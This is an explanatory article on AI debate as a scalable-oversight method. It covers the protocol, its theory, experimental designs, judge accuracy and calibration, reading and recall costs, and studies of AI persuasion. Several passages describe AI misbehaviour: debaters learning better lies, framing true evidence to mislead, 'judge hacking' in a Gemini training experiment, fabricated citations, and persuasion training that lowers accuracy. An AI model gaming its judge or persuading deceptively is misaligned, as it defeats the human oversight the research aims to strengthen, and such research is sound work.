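# Can lay readers check arguments written by AI? Comprehension, opinion change and debate-based oversight

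## What a human judge of an AI debate has to do

Debate is one of several proposed approaches to scalable oversight, the field that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise more knowledgeable or capable AI systems. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right, and developers use the verdict to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI.

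The judge may be a weaker AI system, but debate was originally proposed for human judges, often lay judges, who have no expertise in the question debated. Training pushes the debaters towards honesty if true arguments win more often with these judges, and towards better lies if false ones do. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether debate helps judges find the right answer, partly because researchers have set up the judge's task in different ways.

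### Why people judge arguments they could not have written

AI developers already train their systems on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. This needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters can't do this, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

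Irving and his co-authors start from the observation that checking is often easier than doing. A person who could not make a robot do a backflip can still watch one and judge how good it was. Computer scientists formalize this contrast with two classes of questions, P and NP. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a reasonable time (time that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question). NP contains those whose answers an algorithm can check in a reasonable time when given the right evidence. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses the standard example, a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. Finding values that make the formula true may take longer than anyone can wait, but checking proposed values takes moments.

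Human readers may have a similar advantage. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites psychological work according to which people are better at evaluating arguments put to them than at scrutinising their own.

Some answers contain flaws too subtle for a human judge to notice. One remedy is to have a second AI system point them out. But its criticism may be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and that reply may also be flawed. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

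### The protocol, step by step

The simplest version of the 2018 game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The original rules let them give the same answer; later experimenters have mostly assigned them opposing ones.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. One suggested instruction is that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.
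5. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, and training makes each system better at winning.

After training, a user needs only the answers from step 2. The arguments exist to make those answers good.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, without surveying the world's holiday destinations or even listing the merits of these two.

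Many judges will find two rules of the game odd. First, the debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. Bali may have looked obviously right after Bob's opening, and Alaska may have looked obviously right after Alice's reply. Second, a debater loses if a single flaw is exposed, even if their other points still stand. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who sees one point refuted will still believe another that is emotionally convincing, and they think judges may need explicit instruction on this.

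If we model the judge as an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, we can state exactly which further questions an opponent lets the judge settle. On its own, $H(q)$ can answer only questions $q$ in P. With one adviser supplying evidence $x$, it can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ ("there is some $x$ that $H$ accepts"), which make up NP. With an opponent, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, and Alice wins if she can find an $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever reply $y$ Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

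Counting primes shows why this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below $2^{100}$, a 31-digit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. The count for the upper half follows by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it in two, Bob picks again, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. With some arithmetic and one primality test, the judge has caught an error in a count that nobody could repeat by hand. If Alice's total is true, Bob has no winning reply.

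Irving and colleagues treat these results as analogies. The algorithm $H$ applies its rules without slips, and people do not.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Arithmetic guarantees this in the prime-counting game, but in a debate over medicine or history it depends on what the judge finds convincing. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

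The evidence in "AI Safety via Debate" is modest. In its one formal experiment, two programs, one honest and one lying, argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of the image, which the debaters chose and revealed one at a time. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it was given six random pixels. The liar had to name its false digit at the start of these debates. When it could adapt its claim during the debate, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%. The experiment involved no people or language, and the debaters could not falsify a pixel, so it provides little evidence about how well readers can judge arguments. The researchers also played an informal game in which human debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and found lying extremely difficult once everyone knew how to play.

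They also listed ways in which people might fail as judges. The main one is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes. Bob may have a good refutation that fails to persuade the judge because it depends on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questioned whether debate's premise holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that a debater can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing how to frame true evidence.

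Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned these doubts into a research programme. They describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could reach better answers than they would alone. A judge who welcomes misleading evidence for a favoured view, and resists hearing why it is misleading, will reward the debaters for supplying more of it. If this is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition, and it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many. Their main conclusion, which does not depend on a sharp threshold, is that researchers have to run experiments to find out how good people are at judging, because this cannot be worked out mathematically.

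AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all three roles and asking whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. The word "winning" matters. Debaters chosen at random may simply be bad liars, and an honest victory over them would be no guide to a contest with an AI system trained to win. The task has to meet several conditions too:

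- The experimenters know the right answer and the judge does not.
- The wrong answer is plausible.
- The judge can check at least some facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that only the debaters saw.
- Nothing incidental gives the liar away, such as the extra time it takes to invent a story.

The first condition causes a lasting difficulty because researchers can measure debate's success only on questions with known answers, which are not the questions developers want to use it for.

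### What experimenters compare debate with

Any claim that debate helps needs a comparison. Michael and colleagues introduced the usual one, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the adviser before choosing. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where the person hears from only one source, which may be defending something false. They gave the consultant twice a debater's length limit to keep the amount of argument per round the same.

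Because of the even split, a judge who always agrees with the consultant gets exactly half the questions right, however capable the consultant is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one. A judge who always agrees then gets the same score as the consultant, and this score is the deference baseline. If an AI system answers 85% of questions correctly and a judge reaches 80% after reading its arguments carefully, the judge would have done better to accept every answer without reading the arguments.

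Zhang and colleagues compare a person's ordinary use of one AI model to consultancy. Open consultancy seems the closer match, since the model usually picks its own answer.

Researchers also need debaters who are more capable than the judge, which was hard to arrange when AI systems were worse than people at most things. Irving and colleagues suggested using information asymmetry instead, where the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues had debaters read science-fiction stories that were about 28,000 characters long on average, while the judge saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, the judge had almost no prior knowledge to rely on.

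This makes for a clean experiment, but it tests only one kind of gap. A debater can quote a crucial paragraph that the reader has not seen, but quoting more of a derivation may not help a reader who cannot follow it. Kenton and colleagues make much the same objection, since they expect superhuman AI to exceed people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in access to facts. They therefore added tasks in which judge and debaters see the same material and differ only in ability.

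### Reading, understanding, changing one's mind and being right

User studies of AI-written arguments measure four outcomes. Reading time is how long the reader spends on the argument. Comprehension is whether the reader can say what the argument was, and is called recall when the test comes later. Opinion change is the difference between a reader's answer or rating before and after reading, whether or not it moves towards the truth. Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the known correct answer. A good result on one of these outcomes does not guarantee a good result on the others, though people often assume it does.

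Judges have to weigh accuracy against reading time, and Michael and colleagues scored their judges on both. A judge's score was $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Suppose another round would raise that probability from 70% to 75%. This would add about 0.10 to the score, more than the 0.05 deducted for the round, so the judge should ask for it. Going from 90% to 93% would add slightly less than 0.05, so the judge should stop.

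Judges do not always need to understand the subject to reach the right verdict, and following the debate does not guarantee one. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over an enormous proof that comes down to one small step: if the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. When Irving and Askell tried an informal debate on theoretical computer science, however, the lay judge picked the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

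Opinion change is the easiest of the four to mistake for success. Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose the right one of two answers before reading an argument, and 30 readers switch after reading it. Accuracy could then be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on which readers switched.

| Who switches | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only readers who were wrong | 30 | 0 | 90 |
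| Equal numbers from each side | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| 30% of each side | 12 | 18 | 54 |
| Only readers who were right | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Opinion change is 30% in every row. In the third row, readers who were initially right are as likely to change their answers as those who were initially wrong, and accuracy still falls because more readers were initially right.

Good designs measure switches from wrong to right answers separately from switches from right to wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, showed them a debate, and asked again. They also had about half their judges start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. When initial answers are evenly split between right and wrong, indiscriminate switching leaves accuracy at 50%, so a rise or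 fall is easier to interpret. Kenton and colleagues instead compared judging after a debate with a separate condition in which the judge answered unaided. That comparison gives the debate's net effect but not how many judges it misled.

### Discrimination, calibration and the Brier score

Discrimination is how much more often correct arguments win readers over than incorrect ones do. Suppose that in a consultancy experiment 70% of readers accept the adviser's answer when it is right and 55% accept it when it is wrong. Discrimination is 15 percentage points. Accuracy follows directly. Half the time the adviser is right and 70% of readers are right to accept; half the time the adviser is wrong and 45% are right to refuse; the average is 57.5%. In general, if $a$ and $b$ are the two acceptance rates, accuracy under a fifty-fifty assignment is

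$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

If an adviser is right half the time, readers' accuracy depends only on how much more often it persuades them when right than when wrong. A more persuasive adviser that wins over 85% of readers when right and 70% when wrong leaves their accuracy at 57.5%. The gap between the two rates can also disappear. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies, AI judges were equally convinced whether or not the consultant had picked the correct answer.

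A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they give at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters for training because a debater's reward can depend on the judge's confidence. In Michael and colleagues' study, each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's side, so a judge who was overconfident in a wrong answer gave the dishonest debater too high a score.

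The Brier score is a common measure of how good stated probabilities are. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. Suppose a judge picks answers in four debates with confidence of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and is wrong only in the last. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their mean is 0.125. A second judge makes the same four picks but claims to be certain every time, so the squared gaps are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.25. Both judges have an accuracy of 75%, but the second has the same Brier score as someone who says "50%" every time.

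Exaggerating confidence worsens a judge's expected score under this rule. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the judge states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $p = q$. The logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used has the same property but penalises confident errors much more heavily. Calibration alone does not make a judge useful, because a judge who gives each side 50% in every debate between a right and a wrong answer is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which answer is right.

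### How far anyone uses debate

Debate is still a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols like debate in production, and none seems to have been publicly reported by early December. AI systems do check AI-written work on a large scale in other ways. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) described a model at OpenAI that comments on every internal code change as a single reviewer, with no opponent or judge.

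The work closest to real use is a Google DeepMind experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. The model wrote solutions in one role and attacked them in another, and a weaker Gemini model decided which side had won. Debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than training without a critic did. It also produced judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words to control it.

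No person judged those debates, and the team does not expect people to judge most debates in future. In a post on the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too many for a person to judge quickly. They expect AI judges to supply the training rewards while people write the rules of debate, audit the results and revise the design. People would then read far fewer debates, but to audit a verdict they would still have to follow the arguments that produced it.

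## How long AI-written arguments take to read and what readers retain

Judges cannot weigh a refutation that they skimmed or have forgotten by the end of the debate, so checking can fail at the reading stage. This failure is easy to miss, because a judge who picks between two answers without reading anything will still be right about half the time. Most research on how people read AI-written text has used news articles, encyclopedia entries and health information, so the results apply only indirectly to debate judges.

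### The reading cost of a short debate

In their debates, Carro and colleagues gave each of the two debaters three turns of up to 100 words, keeping the turns short to hold human judges' attention. The whole transcript was therefore at most 600 words long.

For an ordinary reading speed, we can use the eye-tracking recordings with which Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, tested a model of reading. An eye tracker records where a person is looking from moment to moment, so researchers can add up the time spent on each word, including any second look. Readers averaged 193 milliseconds per word on newspaper articles and 200 on a separate set of short passages. At the slower of these speeds, the debate takes

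$$600 \times 0.2\ \text{seconds} = 120\ \text{seconds}.$$

Two minutes is enough to read the text once, but leaves no time to read the question and the proposed answers, go back to check whether a debater dealt with an objection, or think.

People given a page of arguments and no time limit take longer. Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, showed 212 people a web page with 18 statements for and against a proposal. Each statement was at most 210 characters long, so all 18 came to roughly 600 words at most. Participants spent a little under four minutes on the page on average, but 81% of them also wrote a contribution in that time, and about three-quarters also saw a summary. Four minutes still seems more realistic than two for judging a 600-word debate.

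Reading one debate takes little time, but the time adds up over many. At four minutes each, a person working for eight hours without a break could read 120 debates. At 200 milliseconds per word, reading a million-word record of a long AI task once would take about 56 hours.

### Is AI-written text slower to read?

Cekini and colleagues studied whether AI prose takes longer to read. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to rewrite 496 news articles in its own words, keeping the same facts and leaving out nothing of substance. They then estimated reading times without human readers, using RoBERTa-RT, a language model they had trained on eye-tracking recordings to predict how long people look at each word.

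| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites were shorter overall, but the reading-time model predicted that readers would spend slightly longer on each word. The AI used longer and rarer words, which usually slow readers down, but its words were also easier to guess from the preceding text, which usually speeds readers up.

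The difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word adds up to only about two seconds over a 600-word debate. It is much smaller than RoBERTa-RT's typical error, which was 15 to 16 milliseconds per word on texts outside its training data. Averaging over 496 pairs reduces random errors but not consistent ones. The model was trained on data from people reading newspaper articles, a detective novel and encyclopedia-style texts. If people read AI prose differently, the predictions could be off in the same direction for every rewrite.

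The study also found that the more the AI model shortened an article, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise (the rank correlation between the change in length and the change in time per word was −0.46). This may matter more for debate, where designers limit the length of each turn to save the judge time and debaters might respond by packing more into every sentence. A limit that halves the number of words would then save less than half of the reading time. This extrapolates from news articles, but it would be easy to test.

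*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) timed 606 people as they each read four short encyclopedia texts, two from Wikipedia and two written by ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Median reading time, adjusted for word count, was about 5% lower for the ChatGPT texts. Readers also rated the ChatGPT texts clearer, with a median of 4.5 on a five-point scale compared with 4.33 for Wikipedia.

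These results may not conflict. Huschens and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a title and a target length, so its articles may have been quicker to read because they contained simpler information. Cekini and colleagues removed that difference by having the AI model rewrite existing articles, but they did not test the articles on readers. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its encyclopedia entries are a poor guide to how a current model argues.

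### What a grade-level formula measures

Readability formulas offer a cheaper way to compare texts, since they need neither readers nor eye trackers. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

The result corresponds to a US school grade, so a score of 12 suggests that a reader needs to have reached the last year of high school. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 18.9 − 15.6, or about 11.

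Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, applied the formula to arguments from an Anthropic experiment. People and the model Claude 3 Opus had each written short arguments for positions such as allowing shops to sell lab-grown meat. The AI arguments averaged grade 13.3 and the human ones 12.2. This difference is modest, equivalent to adding about three words to every sentence or one syllable to every eleventh word. Claude's vocabulary was also more varied.

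The comparison covers 672 reader responses to AI arguments, but 56 claims and four kinds of prompt would make only 224 arguments. Each argument may therefore have entered the analysis three times, which would make the result look more certain than it is. A gap this large would probably remain after correcting for the repetition. But the gap depended on the prompt. When Claude was told to play an expert in persuasion, its arguments scored about the same grade as the human ones.

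*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) likewise found that AI-written messages had more complex syntax, harder vocabulary and higher scores on several readability indices than human-written ones, though this complexity explained at most part of the AI messages' persuasive advantage. The AI messages were also much longer, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra's news rewrites were slightly shorter than the originals. Length evidently depends on the task and the model, and debate designers can cap it.

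Carrasco-Farré describes these scores as measures of the cognitive effort that a text requires. But the formula only counts words, sentences and syllables, and two sentences show how far the count can depart from difficulty:

- "A free functor is a left adjoint" has seven words and nine syllables, and scores about grade 2.
- "My grandmother's refrigerator is unfortunately empty" has six words and 17 syllables, and scores about grade 20.

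Most adults cannot follow the first sentence, but a child can follow the second. The formula also gives a valid argument the same score when its sentences are shuffled, and inserting "not" in the wrong place barely changes the score. Judges of a debate often find it hardest to see whether one statement answers another, which syllable counts don't measure.

### Harder by the formula, clearer to readers

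Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, compared readability scores with readers' opinions. They collected 1,498 false claims about COVID-19 and professional fact-checkers' articles rebutting them, then had three AI models write rebuttals of the same claims. The AI articles scored as significantly harder to read than the fact-checkers' articles on both readability formulas, one of which was Flesch-Kincaid.

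The researchers then recruited 99 American adults and showed each five pairs of articles, one by a person and one by an AI model, without mentioning AI. They used only pairs in which the two articles were similar in length. Participants judged the AI article clearer in 62% of the 495 comparisons.

Readers explained this preference partly by features that the formulas ignore. They liked articles that began with the main point and stayed on it, and they found some of the human-written articles scattered or angry. Still, readers were more likely to prefer the AI article for clarity when its Flesch-Kincaid grade was lower relative to the human article's.

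But readers can find a text clear without having understood it. Zhou and colleagues did not test their readers' comprehension or assess whether the articles were accurate. Their readers judged the AI article clearer in 308 of the 495 comparisons, more complete in 307 and more persuasive in 306. Such similar counts suggest that many readers formed one overall impression and reported it three times. Part of that impression came from references to reputable sources, which the researchers note made the AI articles seem professional even when the citations were wrong or did not exist. A debate judge who relies on the same impression of clarity would be rewarding presentation.

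### What readers remember

A reader may find an argument clear and still lose track of it. For example, by a debater's third turn, a judge has to know what the other side said in its first turn and whether anyone has answered it.

Rieger and colleagues tested recall directly. Their participants had strong views on one of three proposals: legalising the choice of a baby's sex, abandoning school uniforms, or abolishing capital punishment. Each participant saw one of four versions of the debate page. One version had only the 18 statements, and the other three added a summary of the main arguments, with different messages encouraging people to read it. People wrote all the statements, so the experiment tested memory for debates in general, not for AI prose.

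Immediately afterwards, participants saw ten arguments, six that had appeared on the page and four that had not. For each, they answered that someone had made it, that no one had, or that they did not remember. The researchers had predicted that summaries would help people recall arguments against their own view, but recall of these arguments did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.59). The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but perhaps not a small one.

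Participants showed no sign of biased memory either. They answered correctly for 68% of the arguments that supported their views and 64% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for debate, where the judge has to remember both sides, but the arguments were short statements that participants read at their own pace and seemed to enjoy.

Participants correctly recognised 82.5% of the arguments that had been on the page, but correctly rejected only 42.6% of those that had not. For the other absent arguments, they either answered "yes" or could not remember. Their overall score was 66.5%, compared with the 60% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

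A large part of a judge's job is noticing when an objection goes unanswered, because one unanswered objection should lose a debate. A judge who vaguely remembers a reply that was never given will let the flawed argument stand. Keeping the transcript on screen should help because the judge can check it, but checking adds to the reading time and works only if the judge suspects that something is missing.

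Participants who opened the full summary spent longer on the page and did better on the recall test than those who left part of it hidden (70% correct compared with 59%). Keener participants may have been more likely to open the full summary, so neither difference shows that summaries work.

### Which arguments readers look at

Judges may also read one side more carefully than the other. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, used an eye tracker to test whether an AI debate draws people's attention to views they disagree with. They recruited 40 people, 37 of whom provided data for the main comparison. Each participant explored four controversial questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, by reading a debate between characters that GPT-4 played, and four other questions by using a search tool that listed web articles for and against.

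Participants spent 52% of their looking time on content opposing their prior belief in the AI debates and 54% with the search tool. The researchers had predicted a higher share for the debates, but the data did not support this (one-sided p = 0.83). Participants more prone to confirmation bias, which means favouring information that fits what one already believes, looked less at opposing content. The debate format may have weakened that link, but the evidence was inconclusive (p = 0.085).

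The shares above 50% overstate how willingly people in the AI debates read the other side. Participants could choose which characters took part, and on average they picked about one fewer who disagreed with them than who agreed. The researchers adjusted the shares for the number of characters on each side, so the shares don't reflect this avoidance. The researchers also left out cases in which someone had looked at only one side.

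When debate is used for oversight, the judge is given both debaters' arguments and cannot choose which characters to read, but may still read one side more carefully than the other. Unlike oversight debates, the GPT-4 debates had no correct answer, so participants who skipped the opposing side did not risk being wrong.

Looking time is an ambiguous measure. Cekini and colleagues treat more time on a word as a sign that it is harder to process, whereas Shi and colleagues treat more time on an argument as a sign of interest. Both interpretations are reasonable, and researchers cannot tell from eye-tracking data which one is correct. Shi and colleagues suggest that the search tool may have scored well partly because its articles were dense. Several participants complained about unfamiliar words and long documents. They found GPT-4's short, bulleted arguments easier to get through, though repetitive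 in later rounds.

### Whether judges understood the debate

It is hard to find experiments that measure how well judges understood an AI debate, separately from which answer they chose. Reading studies sometimes use comprehension questions only to check that participants were paying attention. Huschens and colleagues did this, asking two questions after each text. Readers did equally well on the ChatGPT and Wikipedia texts, which the researchers take as a sign of comparable comprehension. But the median number of mistakes was zero out of eight, so the questions were too easy to show whether one kind of text was easier to understand than the other.

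Minimum reading times are an even weaker check. Rieger and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on the debate page, which removed two participants. Zhou and colleagues required more than five minutes in total for five pairs of articles, which came to about 3,400 words. Someone could meet this minimum by spending 90 milliseconds per word, less than half the time that readers took in the eye-tracking recordings.

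Verdicts cannot replace the missing measurement of comprehension. A judge who sides with the wrong debater may have overlooked the decisive rebuttal, or understood it and found it weak. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but a shorter transcript might help a judge who overlooked the rebuttal and would not help one who found it unconvincing.

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing understanding by asking some judges a question related to the one debated. For example, a judge might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. The judge would then answer whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight, which should be easier for someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed. Human judges' accuracy on such questions rose by too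 little to rule out chance. Even a clear improvement would not have shown whether they had followed the arguments or only learned the conclusion.

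## How far AI arguments change people's opinions

Few experiments test whether judges understood an AI debate, but many test whether AI arguments change people's minds. The largest involve tens of thousands of participants. In most of them, a single AI system argues one side of a political question and nobody argues back. They therefore measure how much one debater could change a judge's opinion, but not what happens when a second debater argues the other side.

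### How researchers measure a shift in opinion

Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They then read an argument, either as a single text or in a chat, and rate their agreement again. Some studies average the answers to three similar questions, which reduces random error in each rating.

The second rating can differ from the first for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. People have second thoughts, answer carelessly or guess what the researchers hope to see. Experimenters therefore also record ratings before and after something irrelevant, and assign people to the argument or the irrelevant material at random. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used paragraphs on subjects such as coral reefs and lighthouses. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026),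 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a chat with an AI model about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is then

$$\text{effect} = \text{mean final rating after the argument} - \text{mean final rating after the control}.$$

Suppose both groups start at 40, and the group that reads the argument ends at 52 while the control group ends at 42. The argument's effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group also rose by 2.

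An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in ten moved by 100. It also doesn't show how many people changed sides, which matters more when a judge has to choose between two answers. In the 2026 experiments with a non-political chat as the control, 48% of the participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI model. Between 24% and 34% did so after talking to a person, depending on the kind of person.

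*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on the size of a typical shift. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. A single 200-word message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by about 9 and 10.5 points. Across the experiments, conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

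These shifts in opinion fade. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The fading matters little for oversight, because a debate judge gives a verdict straight away. Some of the effect did last for months, which suggests that participants had not merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

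### Is AI writing itself more persuasive?

Röttger and colleagues compared AI and human versions of the same person's opinion. Writers listed their reasons for a view on a British political issue and wrote a paragraph defending it. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from the same list, and the writer could edit the result. Another 7,996 people each read five paragraphs, including one control, without knowing that AI was involved. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than the human ones, a small difference compared with the six or seven points that a whole message can produce.

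The difference came from pairs in which AI had greatly changed the impression the writer made. Each version had been rated earlier for how clear, confident or knowledgeable the writer seemed. The AI version had an advantage of 2.87 points in the pairs where these ratings differed most, and no detectable advantage where they differed least.

The researchers selected these pairs rather than varying the polish at random, so the result doesn't establish that polish persuades by itself. AI also tended to change impressions most where the human paragraph was weak. Writers who had seemed unusually unconfident gained about 18 points of perceived confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained less than three. Part of the result may therefore be that competent paragraphs beat poor ones, an advantage neither side would have in a debate between two copies of the same model.

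### Training and prompting for persuasion

The 2025 experiments also tested what makes a conversational AI more persuasive. Personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

The training result is the most relevant to debate. The researchers trained a second model on tens of thousands of conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the AI persuader generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift that openly available models achieved without it. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, which were already more persuasive.

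Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A debater that learns to win over judges is under similar pressure, but its opponent has a reason to expose false claims, while nothing in these conversations penalized them.

### AI against expert persuaders

Earlier studies found a smaller difference between AI and human persuaders. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested written messages on divisive US issues with 4,955 participants and found that GPT-4's messages were roughly as persuasive as the experts'. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in live debates. GPT-4 was more likely than a human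 opponent to increase agreement when it had personal details about the person it was debating, but the human debaters had no financial incentive to try hard.

In the 2026 experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or a recent AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

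| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Their effect on opinions rose by only one point, which could be chance. AI also had a larger effect than people in a separate experiment that measured donations instead of opinion ratings. Conversations with Claude raised the average donation to a children's charity by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

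The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without that restriction, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The researchers think the AI wins by making more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the restriction. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims predicted 75%. But the number of claims can't explain everything, because the reported increase after coaching implies that debaters made only four or five per conversation, and they were still as persuasive as an AI that made 12.

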